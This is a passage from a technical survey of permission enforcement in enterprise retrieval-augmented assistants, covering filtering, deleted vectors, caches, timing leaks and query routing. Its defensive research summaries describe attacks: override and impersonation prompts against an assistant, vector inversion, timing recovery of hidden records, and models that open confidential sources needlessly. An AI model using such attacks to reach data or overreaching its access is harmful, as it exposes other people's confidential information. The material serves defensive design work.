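Some RAG systems add a knowledge graph to the vector search. Software picks out the names in each passage and links the passage to an entry for each name. After the search finds permitted passages, the system follows these links to collect related ones. In the systems Thornton studied, passages have labels but the entries for names don't, because a supplier such as "CloudCorp" may appear in many tenants' documents. The system can therefore go from a permitted passage to "CloudCorp" and on to another tenant's confidential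 passage without any check.

Ordinary questions were enough to cause this. In an artificial collection of 1,000 company documents, 95% of questions brought at least one forbidden item into the prompt, compared with 70% for the Enron emails and 8.5% for the annual reports. Rechecking the tenant and sensitivity labels on everything the graph returned reduced all three rates to zero. The check also removed every entry for a name, because those entries have blank tenant labels, which never match. In the artificial collection, the check cut the average prompt from 110 items to 56, although only 16 of the 110 were forbidden.

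Thornton then corrupted the labels in two tests. The first randomly changed the sensitivity labels on up to 5% of the items in the graph, and leakage stayed at zero. Thornton explains that the tenant label, which the test did not change, prevents most of the leakage. In the second test, an attacker planted documents with forged tenant labels, at rates of up to 10%. Leakage again stayed at zero, because the forgery changed only the attacker's own documents and the entries for names still failed the check.

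These results do not cover every kind of labelling error. A confidential passage from the user's own department, wrongly marked public, would pass both checks. Thornton does not specify whether the test scored passages by their original or corrupted labels, so it is unclear whether the test would have counted this as a leak. Neither test included a genuine confidential document with the wrong tenant label. If X's contract carries Y's label, Y's account manager can read it, and checks that rely on labels cannot detect the error.

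The tests support keeping separate labels for owner and sensitivity, so that one error doesn't remove all the protection. Thornton also advises that the system, never the person uploading a document, should assign the labels, and that the company should regularly compare them with the original records. Few researchers have worked on defences at this stage. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers mainly about attacks through planted content, but only four mainly about protecting the collection.

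### Deleted vectors

Deleting a document from the index may only hide it. Many vector databases use an index called HNSW, a network that links each vector to its nearest neighbours so that a search can follow the links. Removing a vector would break the paths through it, so the database usually marks it as deleted but leaves it in place.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia articles into the ChromaDB database and deleted 500. Queries no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers recovered all of their vectors, practically unchanged, by reading the index file directly. FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function for this type of index. The evidence for a third product, Weaviate, is indirect because the researchers couldn't read its file format, but its files grew after the deletion instead of shrinking.

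An attacker would need access to the files, which a database administrator or someone with a stolen backup would have, and would then have to turn the vectors back into text. Chakraborttii and colleagues used a ready-made inversion model on 98 biographies of living people and recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. They recovered 49.9% of surnames from artificial patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. These results suggest that X's name is more at risk than the purchasing manager's phone number.

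Reconstructions of real intensive care notes scored below 0.01 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1, compared with 0.207 for Wikipedia. *Protection Is Not One Event* cautions that such a low score shows that the attacker is weak, not that the database is safe. After the researchers trained the inversion model on medical text, the score rose to 0.232 on held-out records. The ready-made model also scored only 0.020 on vectors from an OpenAI encoder, but Elaasar and Lopes had far more success with models trained for an OpenAI encoder.

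Rebuilding the index without the deleted vectors removes them from the current files but not from older backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the deleted vectors in place and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors, against 2.25 seconds for a rebuild, and nothing was recoverable afterwards. It works only if the key is gone, and an ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk too. The researchers acknowledge that any copy of the vectors made before the encryption is still readable, which is the same weakness they criticise in rebuilding. To cover backups as well, the company would have to encrypt the vectors from the day it stores them, as Zhou, Feng and Yang propose, and destroy the key when it deletes the document.

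Soft deletion also affects reclassified documents. If the manufacturer finds that a manual labelled public contains X's terms and moves it to the confidential store, the public store may keep the old vector. If an outside company hosts the public store, the manufacturer has to ask that company to rebuild the index and delete its backups.

### Copies in caches and logs

Confidential text also ends up outside the index. *Securing RAG* (2025) lists exposure during embedding and exposure during prompting as separate risks. When the company builds the index, a rented embedding service receives the text of every passage and may keep a record of it. The model's provider may also keep a record.

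Caches can bypass the permission check. To save time, an assistant may store its answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. If X's account manager asks what discount applies to spare parts and a trainee later asks the same thing, the cache may return X's discount without a search, and so without a check. A stored answer therefore needs the strictest label among the passages it was based on, and the assistant must compare that label with the user's current permissions before reusing the answer.

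Logs are harder to restrict because auditors and engineers need to read them. A log that stores full prompts gradually becomes a second copy of the confidential store, usually with a different set of readers. If the log records each passage's ID instead of its text, an auditor can still see which passages the assistant retrieved, but needs permission to open them. Users' questions can be confidential too, so the log also needs its own access rules and a limit on how long the company keeps entries.

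## Enforcing permissions inside the search

When the trainee on the support desk asks about the discount on spare parts, the search has to apply the labels. The confidential store contains an internal pricing guide, which all staff may read, and X's discount clause, which the trainee may not. The search should return the guide and leave out the clause.

The system can remove forbidden passages before ranking the rest, remove them after ranking, or search a separate index that never contained them. The database can also apply the rule, so the assistant's programmers don't have to. Any of these can keep X's clause out of the prompt. They differ in the resources they use, how often they also lose the pricing guide, and what a curious user can still work out.

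### Filtering before or after ranking

Pre-filtering restricts the search to permitted passages before ranking them. The system looks up the trainee's identity and groups, turns them into a condition on the label fields (for example, that allowedGroups must include "all staff"), and sends that condition to the database along with the question's vector. If at least k permitted passages exist, the trainee gets k of them.

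Post-filtering ranks all the passages and then removes those the user may not see. The database receives only the vector and returns its k best matches, and the assistant checks each one. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission service, describes filtering retrieved documents this way before they reach the model. Post-filtering lets the assistant check current permissions instead of last night's copy in the index. It also suits companies whose rules are too complicated to express as label fields.

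The disadvantage is that forbidden passages use up places in the top k. If a user may read a share p of the passages, and permission is unrelated to similarity, then

probability that the top k contains no permitted passage = (1 − p)ᵏ

For a trainee who may read 2% of the confidential store, with k = 5, the chance that filtering removes every result is 0.98⁵, or 0.904. About nine searches in ten therefore return nothing, even though permitted passages exist. To get five permitted passages on average, the system has to fetch 5 / 0.02 = 250, and 44% of searches would still yield fewer than five. Getting at least five in 95% of searches requires fetching about 460.

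Whether a user may read a document is often related to how similar it is to their query, which can help or hurt the search. When X's account manager asks about X's contract, the best matches are probably in X's file, so filtering by permission removes few results. When the trainee asks about discounts, the best matches are probably discount clauses in 500 customers' contracts. The trainee may not read any of those contracts, and the pricing guide, which the trainee may read, might rank below all of them.

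The user gets no warning when this happens. The assistant says it found no information, or the model answers from its training alone. A system can keep fetching larger batches until it has five permitted passages, but the search is then slowest for users with the fewest permissions.

### Leaks without a filter

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) tested permission checks on three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 queries, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. The check reduced the share of these queries that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. It added about 19 milliseconds, whereas the model took three to seven seconds to write an answer.

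They also sent 90 hostile prompts, including attempts to override the assistant's instructions or impersonate someone with more rights. Without a check, 62% or 80% of the prompts retrieved another tenant's data, depending on the set-up. With a check, none did, because the check depended on the user's verified identity, not on the wording of the prompt.

In a separate test, Arceo and Narsing replaced real text with artificial vectors, arranged so that different tenants' passages had a similarity of about 0.95. Unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. The researchers deliberately made the tenants hard to tell apart in this test, and the 98–100% figure comes from queries aimed at forbidden documents, so neither result estimates how often ordinary questions would leak.

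The check has to run on the company's server. Arceo and Narsing also tested a version in which software on the user's side ran the assistant and called the filtered search. It leaked nothing either, but someone could modify that software to call an unfiltered search, if the server offers one. Running the whole process on the server prevents this, although it added about three seconds to each answer in these tests.

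A much-cited figure for post-filtering comes from Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026), which found, according to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event*, that fetching the top k results and checking permissions afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". The survey concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. However, it does not specify whether the forbidden passages reached the language model or only the program that filters them, which is an important difference.

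If the forbidden passages reached only the filtering program, the figure is unsurprising. A user who may read two-thirds of a collection would have at least one forbidden passage among the top five in 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% of searches, and a working filter would then remove it. Letting the filtering program receive forbidden passages is still a weakness under least privilege, because a bug or an overly detailed log in that program could expose the text, but it is much less serious than putting them in the prompt. *Authorization-First Retrieval* is about systems of several cooperating AI agents, where more programs may handle the results before a check runs.

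### Permitted passages lost and recovered

Filtering can also improve answers. Researchers usually measure this with Recall@k, the share of the passages a search should find that appear in its first k results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* compared several ways of searching an assistant's memory, using 10,000 artificial histories of group conversations. Each history came with six questions and up to eight distracting facts about other participants. Recall@5 was 0.972 when the system checked permission before ranking, but 0.674 without a permission check, because forbidden facts displaced permitted ones. On one type of question, unfiltered recall fell from 0.974 with no distracting facts to 0.616 with eight, while recall with the early check stayed at 0.974.

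Post-filtering also scored 0.972 in this study, matching the early check in every history. The post-filter ranked 20 items before removing any, so the eight distracting facts could not fill all 20 places. The study therefore supports the claim that checking permissions first does not reduce recall, but it did not test users who are allowed to see only a small share of a large collection, where post-filtering does badly. It also used keyword ranking rather than vectors.

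Arceo and Narsing tested post-filtering on larger collections. Their system fetched five times as many passages as it needed, so 25 for a top five, and then removed the forbidden ones. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, applies the arithmetic above to a user who is allowed to read 20 passages, however large the collection is.

| Passages in the collection | Recall@5 with post-filtering | Permitted passages expected among 25, if the user may read 20 |
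| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.000 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The measured values are exactly 100 divided by the number of passages. Arceo and Narsing don't explain this, but dividing the last column by five gives the same numbers. If that is the reason, recall fell because the user's share of the collection shrank from 20% to 0.04%, not because the collection was large. A user who could read a third of the 50,000 passages would expect about eight permitted ones among 25 and would hardly notice the filter. The match is also suspiciously exact, because with randomly mixed passages, some searches of the smallest collection would have found fewer than five permitted ones, pulling the average below 1.000.

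The filter leaked nothing at any size, so post-filtering can pass every security test and still return almost no results to a user with narrow access rights. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can apply the filter during the vector search, a feature called predicate pushdown. Their system then checks the results again, which adds little overhead and guards against a fault in the database's filter.

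### Vector indexes and row-level security

Pre-filtering is hard in a database that uses an HNSW index, a network of links between neighbouring vectors. A search follows the links towards the question's vector and keeps a list of the best candidates. The length of this list, called the search depth, is adjustable, and a longer list finds more of the right passages but takes more time. The search may run out of links to follow if it ignores every forbidden vector, but if it passes through them, they can crowd permitted ones out of the list. The simplest solution for a user with narrow rights is to skip the index and compare the question with every permitted passage. For someone who may read 2% of 50,000 passages, this takes only 1,000 comparisons.

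Row-level security moves the permission rule into the database. An administrator attaches a policy to a table, such as one that makes a row visible only to members of its allowed groups, and the database adds that policy to every query. A query then returns only permitted rows even if the programmer forgot to filter them. However, an assistant often connects to the database under one shared account, so it must pass on the identity of whoever is asking. If it passes on the wrong identity, the database may return rows that the person isn't allowed to see. The policy must also apply to the shared account, because PostgreSQL exempts administrators and, by default, a table's owner.

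*Beyond Similarity Search* measured 0.2% leakage with simulated bugs in an application's filter and none with filtering in PostgreSQL. This result is weaker evidence for row-level security than it seems. The paper states that nobody can forget the database's filter, but its printed query has the tenant's name in an ordinary WHERE clause. A programmer has to write that clause each time, and leaving it out would return every tenant's documents. The paper's claim would hold for a row-level security policy, which PostgreSQL offers but the printed query does not use.

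A row-level policy also doesn't guarantee that the database filters before ranking. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) treats PostgreSQL's row-level security as post-filtering when it runs with an HNSW index, because the index returns candidates and the policy then removes some. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, list pgvector, PostgreSQL's vector extension, among the products that filter during the search. Both may be right in different cases. PostgreSQL runs each query in the way it estimates will take the least work, so it may scan the permitted rows in one collection and use the vector index in another.

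*Beyond Similarity Search* reports speed and leakage but not recall, so it doesn't show whether filtered searches miss permitted passages. The query with the most conditions was the fastest, taking 0.25 milliseconds compared with 0.91 for a plain similarity search. The paper attributes the speed of filtered queries to efficient use of indexes, but a search that stops before finding enough permitted passages would also be fast. A builder can test for this by logging in as a user with very narrow rights and searching for passages known to be in that user's files.

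### One index per role

If each role has its own index, the search needs no filter. The support desk's index contains only what the support desk may read, so its top five results are the five best permitted passages. But a passage that 20 roles may read must be stored 20 times. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, separate role indexes took up 27 times as much storage as a single shared one. Dividing the collection by user, or by combination of roles, increased storage more than fiftyfold while improving speed less than twofold.

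HoneyBee, the system they propose, looks for a compromise. It divides the collection into partitions that may overlap, each with its own index, and uses two simple measures:

storage overhead = total size of all partitions ÷ size of the collection

search cost = sum, over the partitions searched, of log(partition size) × f(search depth)

Here f describes how search time grows with search depth. An administrator sets the maximum storage and the minimum recall, and HoneyBee looks for the division with the lowest average search time. Finding the best division would take too much computation for a large company, so HoneyBee uses a faster method that finds a good one. It also stores a table of which partitions to search for each combination of roles.

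A partition can still contain passages that some of its users may not read, so HoneyBee filters the results where necessary. But users may read a larger share of the passages in a partition than in a single shared index, so a shallower search finds enough permitted passages. Compared with row-level security on a shared index, HoneyBee was up to six times as fast and used 1.4 times the storage.

Suppose the manufacturer's confidential store has 50,000 passages, 100 for each of 500 customers. With one partition per customer, an account manager's search is small and fast, but the head of sales, who may read everything, would have to search all 500 partitions. By HoneyBee's formula, at the same search depth, that takes 500 × log(100) ÷ log(50,000), or more than 200, times as much work as searching one index of the whole store. Adding such an index for the head of sales and the legal group, who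 may also read everything, avoids the extra work but doubles the storage. Keeping public documents in their own store saves storage, because otherwise every role's index would need a copy of the manuals.

Storage is cheap, but each copy is another place where confidential text can remain after the company deletes or reclassifies a passage, so the change has to reach every partition that contains it. HoneyBee relies on roles changing less often than the people assigned to them, which is true of a role like "support desk" but less so of roles tied to particular customers.

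An index designed for filtered searches avoids the copies. Zhong and colleagues describe ACORN, a variant of HNSW whose network is built so that a search can still move through it when a filter excludes most of the vectors. ACORN gives better recall and speed than filtering the results of an ordinary HNSW search. A company can also use ACORN within each of HoneyBee's partitions.

### What response times reveal

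Even a filter that never returns a forbidden row can reveal something about it. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, examined databases that run a user's query over all the data and then remove the rows that user may not see. If the query matches hidden rows, the database has to check and discard them, which takes time. They express this as

response time ≈ time to run the query on all rows + time to check permission on the rows it matched

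If nothing matches, the second term is close to zero. If a hidden row matches, the user gets the same empty answer slightly later. Earlier researchers had shown that this delay could confirm whether a guessed value existed. Espiritu and Cash showed that it could expose far more, including entire hidden records. Encrypting the disk did not help, because the database decrypts the data before searching it.

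A similar problem arises in PostgreSQL, where a user's condition might cause a visible error, such as a division by zero, when the database applies it to a hidden row. PostgreSQL therefore normally checks permission first, even though this often means reading the whole table. It makes an exception for simple operators, such as "equals" and "less than", which it marks as leakproof because they cause no visible side effects. It may apply these before the permission policy, which lets it use an index. A leakproof operator reveals nothing in its output, but the time it takes can still depend on hidden rows.

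The remedy is to make the database search only the rows the user is allowed to see. Espiritu and Cash tested this with a database in which doctors could see only patients at their own clinic. They rebuilt the index to sort patients by clinic and then by the searched value. They also rewrote the permission policy in a form the query planner could use, since the planner can't analyze the code inside a function. Either change alone made no difference, but with both in place, an attacker's guesses about whether a hidden row existed were right about half the time, no better than chance.

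This works for a rule like "own clinic only" or "own customers only", but not for one that needs complicated logic for each row. It also requires a new index for every searchable field, which may be impractical in a large table, and it slows searches by staff who are allowed to see everything. Random delays are a weaker defence. Making every query take as long as the slowest would close the gap but make searches considerably slower.

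Espiritu and Cash tested ordinary database fields and keyword search, not vector search. The risk also depends on how much control a user has over the query. Users have little control if the assistant only turns their question into a vector, but much more if it writes database queries on request. Either way, a company can limit how many queries one account may send.

Keyword search scores can also reveal something about hidden text. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines, rank documents partly by how common each word is across the collection, and those statistics can include documents the user isn't allowed to see. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* acknowledges the same limit in its own design, which keeps forbidden items out of the ranking but not out of the shared word statistics. Preventing this leak requires separate statistics for each audience, which an index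 per role would provide.

### Building permission into the vectors

Another approach replaces filters with secret rotations of the vectors. A trusted server assigns each access policy its own rotation and applies it to every vector under that policy before storing it. When a permitted user asks a question, the server applies the same rotation to the question's vector. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so passages under that policy keep their scores. Passages under other policies have different rotations, so they score close to zero and rank at the bottom.

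Some systems add an anchor, a set of extra coordinates that is the same for every vector under one policy and perpendicular to those of other policies. Nouyep and colleagues derive how long an anchor must be. If it has length M, and the system rescales every vector to length one, the scores become

same policy: (s + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policy: s′ / (1 + M²)

where s and s′ are the scores without the anchor, each between −1 and 1. The numerator is at least M² − 1 for a permitted passage and at most 1 for a forbidden one. Every permitted passage therefore ranks above every forbidden one if M² is greater than 2.

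This puts forbidden passages last but doesn't remove them. If a policy covers only three passages and the system fetches five, the other two come from someone else's files unless a further check removes them. Nouyep and colleagues' tests could not reveal this problem, because each of their nine policies covered 400 documents and they fetched ten at a time. Without protection, every query returned at least one forbidden document, and 86% of results were forbidden. The transformations reduced both figures to zero and raised recall@10 from 0.28 to 0.44, the same as with ordinary pre-filtering.

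This approach is used so that the company renting out the database never receives the original vectors. Nouyep and colleagues found that this protection is weaker than it looks. A user who colluded with the company to obtain 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed vectors could recover other original vectors well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the system and the encoder, the user could create questions that the database would treat as authorised. Such pairs are not normally available, so these results describe what happens after a partial breach.

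The database operator could also sort the stored vectors by policy without any pairs, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score was about zero in the unprotected database, so the transformations that kept users out of one another's documents also revealed to the operator which documents belonged together. In the manufacturer's case, the operator would learn how many customers have separate files and roughly how large each file is, but not the customers' names.

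A wrong anchor value can also ruin the search. One published implementation uses a billion, which works in databases that compare vectors by distance. In a database that uses cosine similarity, the formula divides the differences between passages by about 10¹⁸, making them smaller than the computer's rounding error. Recall fell to 0.02, although the policies remained separate.

Nouyep and colleagues suggest having the server authenticate each question before the database accepts it, and changing the secret transformations regularly, but have tested neither. If the manufacturer runs its own database, ordinary pre-filtering gives the same recall without these complications. If it rents one and wants to keep the vectors secret, encryption designed for searching is better than rotation.

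### Answers that several people will see

The methods described so far all check one user's permissions. But staff also use assistants in group chats and shared channels, where one person asks and everyone reads the answer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that these assistants check permission when they retrieve a document but not when they post the output. If X's account manager asks about X's discount in a channel that includes the trainee, the search correctly approves the manager's request, but the trainee also learns the discount.

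*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* proposes checking everyone who will see the answer. The assistant may use a passage only if

people in the conversation ⊆ people who may read the passage

so one person without permission is enough to exclude it. If the system can't establish who is present, it uses only public material. For the manufacturer, the rule works like this:

| Who will see the answer | Public manual | Staff pricing guide | X's contract |
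| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X's account manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| X's account manager and the trainee | Yes | Yes | No |
| X's account manager and an unidentified guest | Yes | No | No |

Adding people to a conversation can only reduce what the assistant may use. In a channel with 50 members, it might be able to use little more than the manuals. A company could have the assistant answer the account manager privately instead. A refusal in the channel should not reveal that X's contract exists.

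A simpler design gives every conversation its own memory and shares nothing between them. This is safe, but it makes too much permitted information unavailable. If the account manager tells a group that includes a colleague, Bob, about a delivery date, Bob should be able to ask about it later in a private chat, but separate memories prevent the system from retrieving it there. In the tests, separate memories gave a Recall@5 of 0.740, compared with 0.972 for a shared memory that checked the permissions of everyone present. Neither design put a forbidden item into the model's prompt. The shared design was tested on 200,000 prompts, half from each of two implementations.

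These results depend on the system correctly identifying everyone in the conversation. If it mistakes a guest's email address for that of the head of sales, it will apply the rule to the wrong person. The tests used artificial conversations in which identities were correct, but real companies have shared mailboxes, forwarding addresses and meeting rooms where several people look at one screen.

Membership also changes after the assistant has answered. The check covers the people present when the system builds the prompt, but many chat services show new members the earlier messages. If the trainee joins the account team's channel a week later, they can read X's discount there, and no new search runs to check their permission. The company can hide old messages from new members, or admit only people who have permission to read everything the assistant has used in the channel.

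## Routing a query to the public or the confidential store

A permission check lets X's account manager access X's file regardless of the query. A separate component, the query router, decides whether a query needs the confidential store.

### What the router may decide

The permission check sets the limit of what a user can reach, and the router may only narrow it:

stores searched = stores the user may search ∩ stores the router picks

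If a trainee asks what the company agreed with X and the router picks the confidential store, the filter inside the search still removes X's passages. A routing error can leave a question unanswered, retrieve more than the user needs, or send the question to the wrong host, but it can't give users access to documents they aren't allowed to read.

This holds only if the permission check runs outside the language model and ignores the router's output. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate of this kind. It checks whether the requester has an active role, whether the role carries authority in its context, whether the document lists that role and, for some documents about a particular person, whether that person is assigned to the requester. The gate refuses the request at the first failed check and returns the rule behind each decision. A router can't be this exact because it has to guess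 from a question's wording what the answer will require.

### The two routing errors and the threshold between them

A false-public error sends the public store a query that needs or contains confidential data. If the account manager asks what X pays for spare parts and the search covers only public documents, the assistant finds nothing or quotes the list price. A false-confidential error opens the confidential store for a query that public documents could answer. When the question is about an error code, for example, passages from X's letters enter the prompt, where the model's provider can read them, and they may push the right manual page out of the top k results.

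Let p be the probability that a query needs confidential data, E the cost of opening the confidential store needlessly, and L the cost of missing a confidential answer. Opening the store has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, because it does harm only when the query didn't need it. Keeping it closed has an expected cost of pL. Opening is cheaper when (1 − p)E < pL, which rearranges to

p > E / (E + L)

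If a missed answer is four times as bad as a needless opening, then E = 1, L = 4 and the threshold is 0.2. For a query with p = 0.1, the expected harm is 0.9 if the router opens the store and 0.4 if it doesn't, so the router should keep it closed. At p = 0.3, the values are 0.7 and 1.2, so the router should open it.

With these values, the router opens the confidential store for many queries that probably don't need it. A company that wants to reduce this can raise E, and setting E equal to L raises the threshold to 0.5. L is also larger for a user about to quote a price to a customer than for one who will notice that the answer is incomplete and ask again.

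The formula also assumes that p is accurate, meaning that about one in five queries the router scores at 0.2 need confidential data. The company can check this only with a sample of queries that people have labelled.

### When an outside company hosts the public store

If the public store runs in-house, a false-public error costs an answer. If an outside company runs it, the error can also expose the query. Let q be the probability that the wording contains something confidential, and H the cost of showing it to the host. Sending the query out now costs pL + qH on average, so the router should keep it in-house when

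p > (E − qH) / (E + L)

If H = 15 and E and L are unchanged, a query with a 5% chance of containing something confidential (q = 0.05) has a threshold of (1 − 0.75) / 5 = 0.05, down from 0.2. Once q exceeds 1/15, or about 7%, the threshold is negative, and the query should stay in-house however unlikely it is to need confidential data.

"Why does the pump at X's new Leeds plant show error 12?" is a query of this kind. The manual contains the answer, but the wording of the query discloses a customer, a site and a fault. Opening X's file would not help. The company needs an in-house copy of the manual, or a way to remove X's name before it sends the query out. A router that can send queries to an outside host therefore has to estimate both p and q.

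The formula treats each query separately, but the host sees all of them. In one example from *MosaicLeaks*, an assistant working with private company documents searches the web twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, then asks in which year Instagram's share of content was 15%. The third query reveals the answer to the first two. This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal a secret when combined. With one small model, an adversary who saw only the searches recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Training the model with a penalty for queries that reveal private information cut this to 6.5% and raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. Prompting models to protect privacy had inconsistent effects.

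When there are several outside hosts, the router can at least limit how many see each query. In *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shams Saryazd and Gandomi (2026) simulated ten sources, each of which publishes the average of its passages' vectors with random noise added. Their router picks three sources based on how closely these averages match the query and how useful and fast each source has been. This cuts the number of recipients by 70%, but all three still see the whole query, whether or not they hold anything relevant. The router's score doesn't account for how sensitive the query is. Only 28.7% of answers were right, compared with 64.5% for a fixed-answer baseline, and Shams Saryazd and Gandomi acknowledge that answer quality needs a new evaluation.

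### Rules, name lists and trained classifiers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways to build a router: keyword rules, a small trained classifier, and a language model. The language model is the most flexible but adds a model call to every query.

For the manufacturer, a rule might open the confidential store whenever a query contains a contract number or a name from the customer list. Such rules are fast, and an auditor can read them. They miss misspelled names and descriptions such as "our biggest client in Leeds". They can also open the store unnecessarily. If a customer is called Summit, a query about planning a summit meeting would trigger the rule.

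*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant in pilot use at a Romanian government agency that had similar trouble with a name list for masking personal data. Some local organisations were named after rivers and villages that were also surnames. Two common words also got onto the list by mistake and damaged about 3,000 passages before anyone noticed. A frequency limit now keeps common words off the list.

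The same assistant uses rules to route questions. For a question about a procedure, it searches mainly official documents. For a request to change a database, it searches past support tickets that contain database code. Adding this routing and keyword search raised the score on an internal test of only 21 questions from 62% to 81%. The test did not measure leakage between stores. Other rules intercept requests for live data about a named beneficiary before they reach the model, which might otherwise present a value from an old ticket as current. Mușetoiu found that with small models such rules were reliable, whereas instructions in the prompt were fragile.

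A classifier trained on labelled queries can recognise a confidential question that names nobody. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (2025) describes RAGRoute, a system that predicts whether each source is relevant to the query. On three benchmarks, its accuracy was between 83% and 91%, and its recall, the share of relevant sources it found, was between 83% and 90%. RAGRoute is designed to favour recall because a missing source usually harms the answer more than an extra one. This is sensible when an extra source only adds time. Retrieving a confidential file unnecessarily does more harm, so the same classifier needs a higher threshold for selecting one.

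### Language models as routers

Many assistants let the language model that writes the answer also choose the source. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested four models on choosing sources for 1,680 retail questions. Average F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's choices that were correct), ranged from 0.34 to 0.60. Even on the simplest questions, no model exceeded 0.70. Choosing between just two stores may be easier.

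Least privilege also depends on what a model does when the public and confidential sources can both answer a query. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 55 invented tasks. In one, an assistant needs the user's arrival terminal to book a ride from an airport. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's travel account, which also contains passport details. All three give the same terminal, so the account offers no advantage. Five open-weight models each completed 3,300 runs per condition.

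| Condition | Runs that opened the confidential source |
| --- | --- |
| No privacy guidance | 30% |
| An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source | 29% |
| A label on each source showing how intrusive it is | 23% |
| The instruction and the labels | 15% |
| No privacy guidance, and the user can't reply | 45% |

The 45% figure is probably the most relevant to the manufacturer, because staff who ask what an error code means can't supply the answer themselves. One model, gpt-oss-120b, opened the confidential source in 42% of runs when the user could not reply, but in only 10% when the user could, largely because it asked the user instead.

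The instruction told models to avoid intrusive sources but didn't identify them. The labels supplied that information but didn't ask models to act on it. Together, the instruction and labels halved the rate. Biéchy and colleagues did not test whether this combination works when the user can't reply, nor did they test the largest commercial models. Even at 15%, models would open a confidential store needlessly too often, so it is safer for a separate router to decide whether the model gets access to that store for each query.

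Routing also differs between products. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave commercial assistants 400 questions about either common knowledge or recent news. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched the web for more than 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions, while Mistral Small searched for only 20% of the news questions. If a company lets the model choose its sources, changing the model also changes the routing, so the company has to measure both kinds of routing error again.

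### Searching public documents first

Another approach is to search the public store first and open the confidential store only if the public evidence is insufficient. Most error-code questions would then never reach the customer files. Insufficient evidence is hard to recognise, however, because a top-k search returns k passages even if none of them contains the answer.

The model that writes the answer is a poor judge of whether the retrieved passages contain it. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" if the passages lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined. Some also declined questions they could have answered, with a maximum of 29.7%.

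Chen and colleagues built RINSE, a separate scorer that runs before the model writes anything. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question and whether any of them offers an answer, and then a small language model evaluates the passages together. Given sufficient and insufficient evidence from the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient evidence higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, so it adds little delay. But a router has a harder task than ranking two sets of evidence, because it has only one set and must compare that set's score with a fixed cut-off.

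Public evidence can also be sufficient and still be wrong. Suppose X's account manager asks, "How long is the warranty on X's pumps?" The public manual clearly states two years, but X negotiated five. A scorer could reasonably accept the manual as sufficient, and the system would then not search the confidential store. The public-first rule should therefore not apply to queries that name a customer.

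*TechRAG* (2026) describes a graded version of the idea that reverses the order, searching internal documents before outside sources. It scores the evidence out of 100. At 80 or more, it answers from the internal documents alone, and between 50 and 79 it adds a targeted outside search. Below 50, it rewords the query and searches internally again before starting a full outside search. The second attempt is worth copying, because a search that fails only because the query was badly worded doesn't justify opening X's file.

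A language model also reviews TechRAG's score and may lower it but not raise it, so its review can only lead to more searching. In a public-first system, the same rule would open the confidential store more often. A company that is more concerned about needless access than missed answers should let the reviewer raise the score but not lower it.

Public-first search is unsuitable when an outside company hosts the public store, because the host would receive every query, including those that only X's file can answer. *As We May Search* (2026) proposes searching local documents first and going to a remote index only with the user's explicit consent. In its tests on 285 legal and clinical queries, masking names in the text left entity leakage at 61% and reduced quality by 24%. The proposed system therefore sends only the query's vector, but Elaasar and Lopes's inversion results show that a vector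 can also reveal a short text.

A system can also ask for the user's consent before it opens the confidential store. The assistant in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) searches a sanitised copy of its memory and restores exact private values only if the query needs them and the user agrees. The manufacturer's assistant could similarly ask, "This needs X's file. Open it?" That would catch some false-confidential errors, at least until users got into the habit of clicking yes.

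### Filters that guard an outside model

Some of the most detailed evidence on recognising confidential queries comes from systems that protect the query from an outside language model. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes SecMulti-RAG, which helps engineers in the Korean car industry write crash-safety reports. It draws on internal documents, reports that experts prepared in advance, and background documents that GPT-4o writes on request. A model on the company's own hardware writes the final report.

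A small fine-tuned model classifies the query as safe or sensitive before anything goes to GPT-4o. If the query is classified as sensitive, the system skips GPT-4o and uses the other two sources. The filter does not control who may read internal documents. Missing a sensitive query exposes the query's wording to an outside company, but not the internal files. This mistake is the false-public error for a query that itself contains confidential data.

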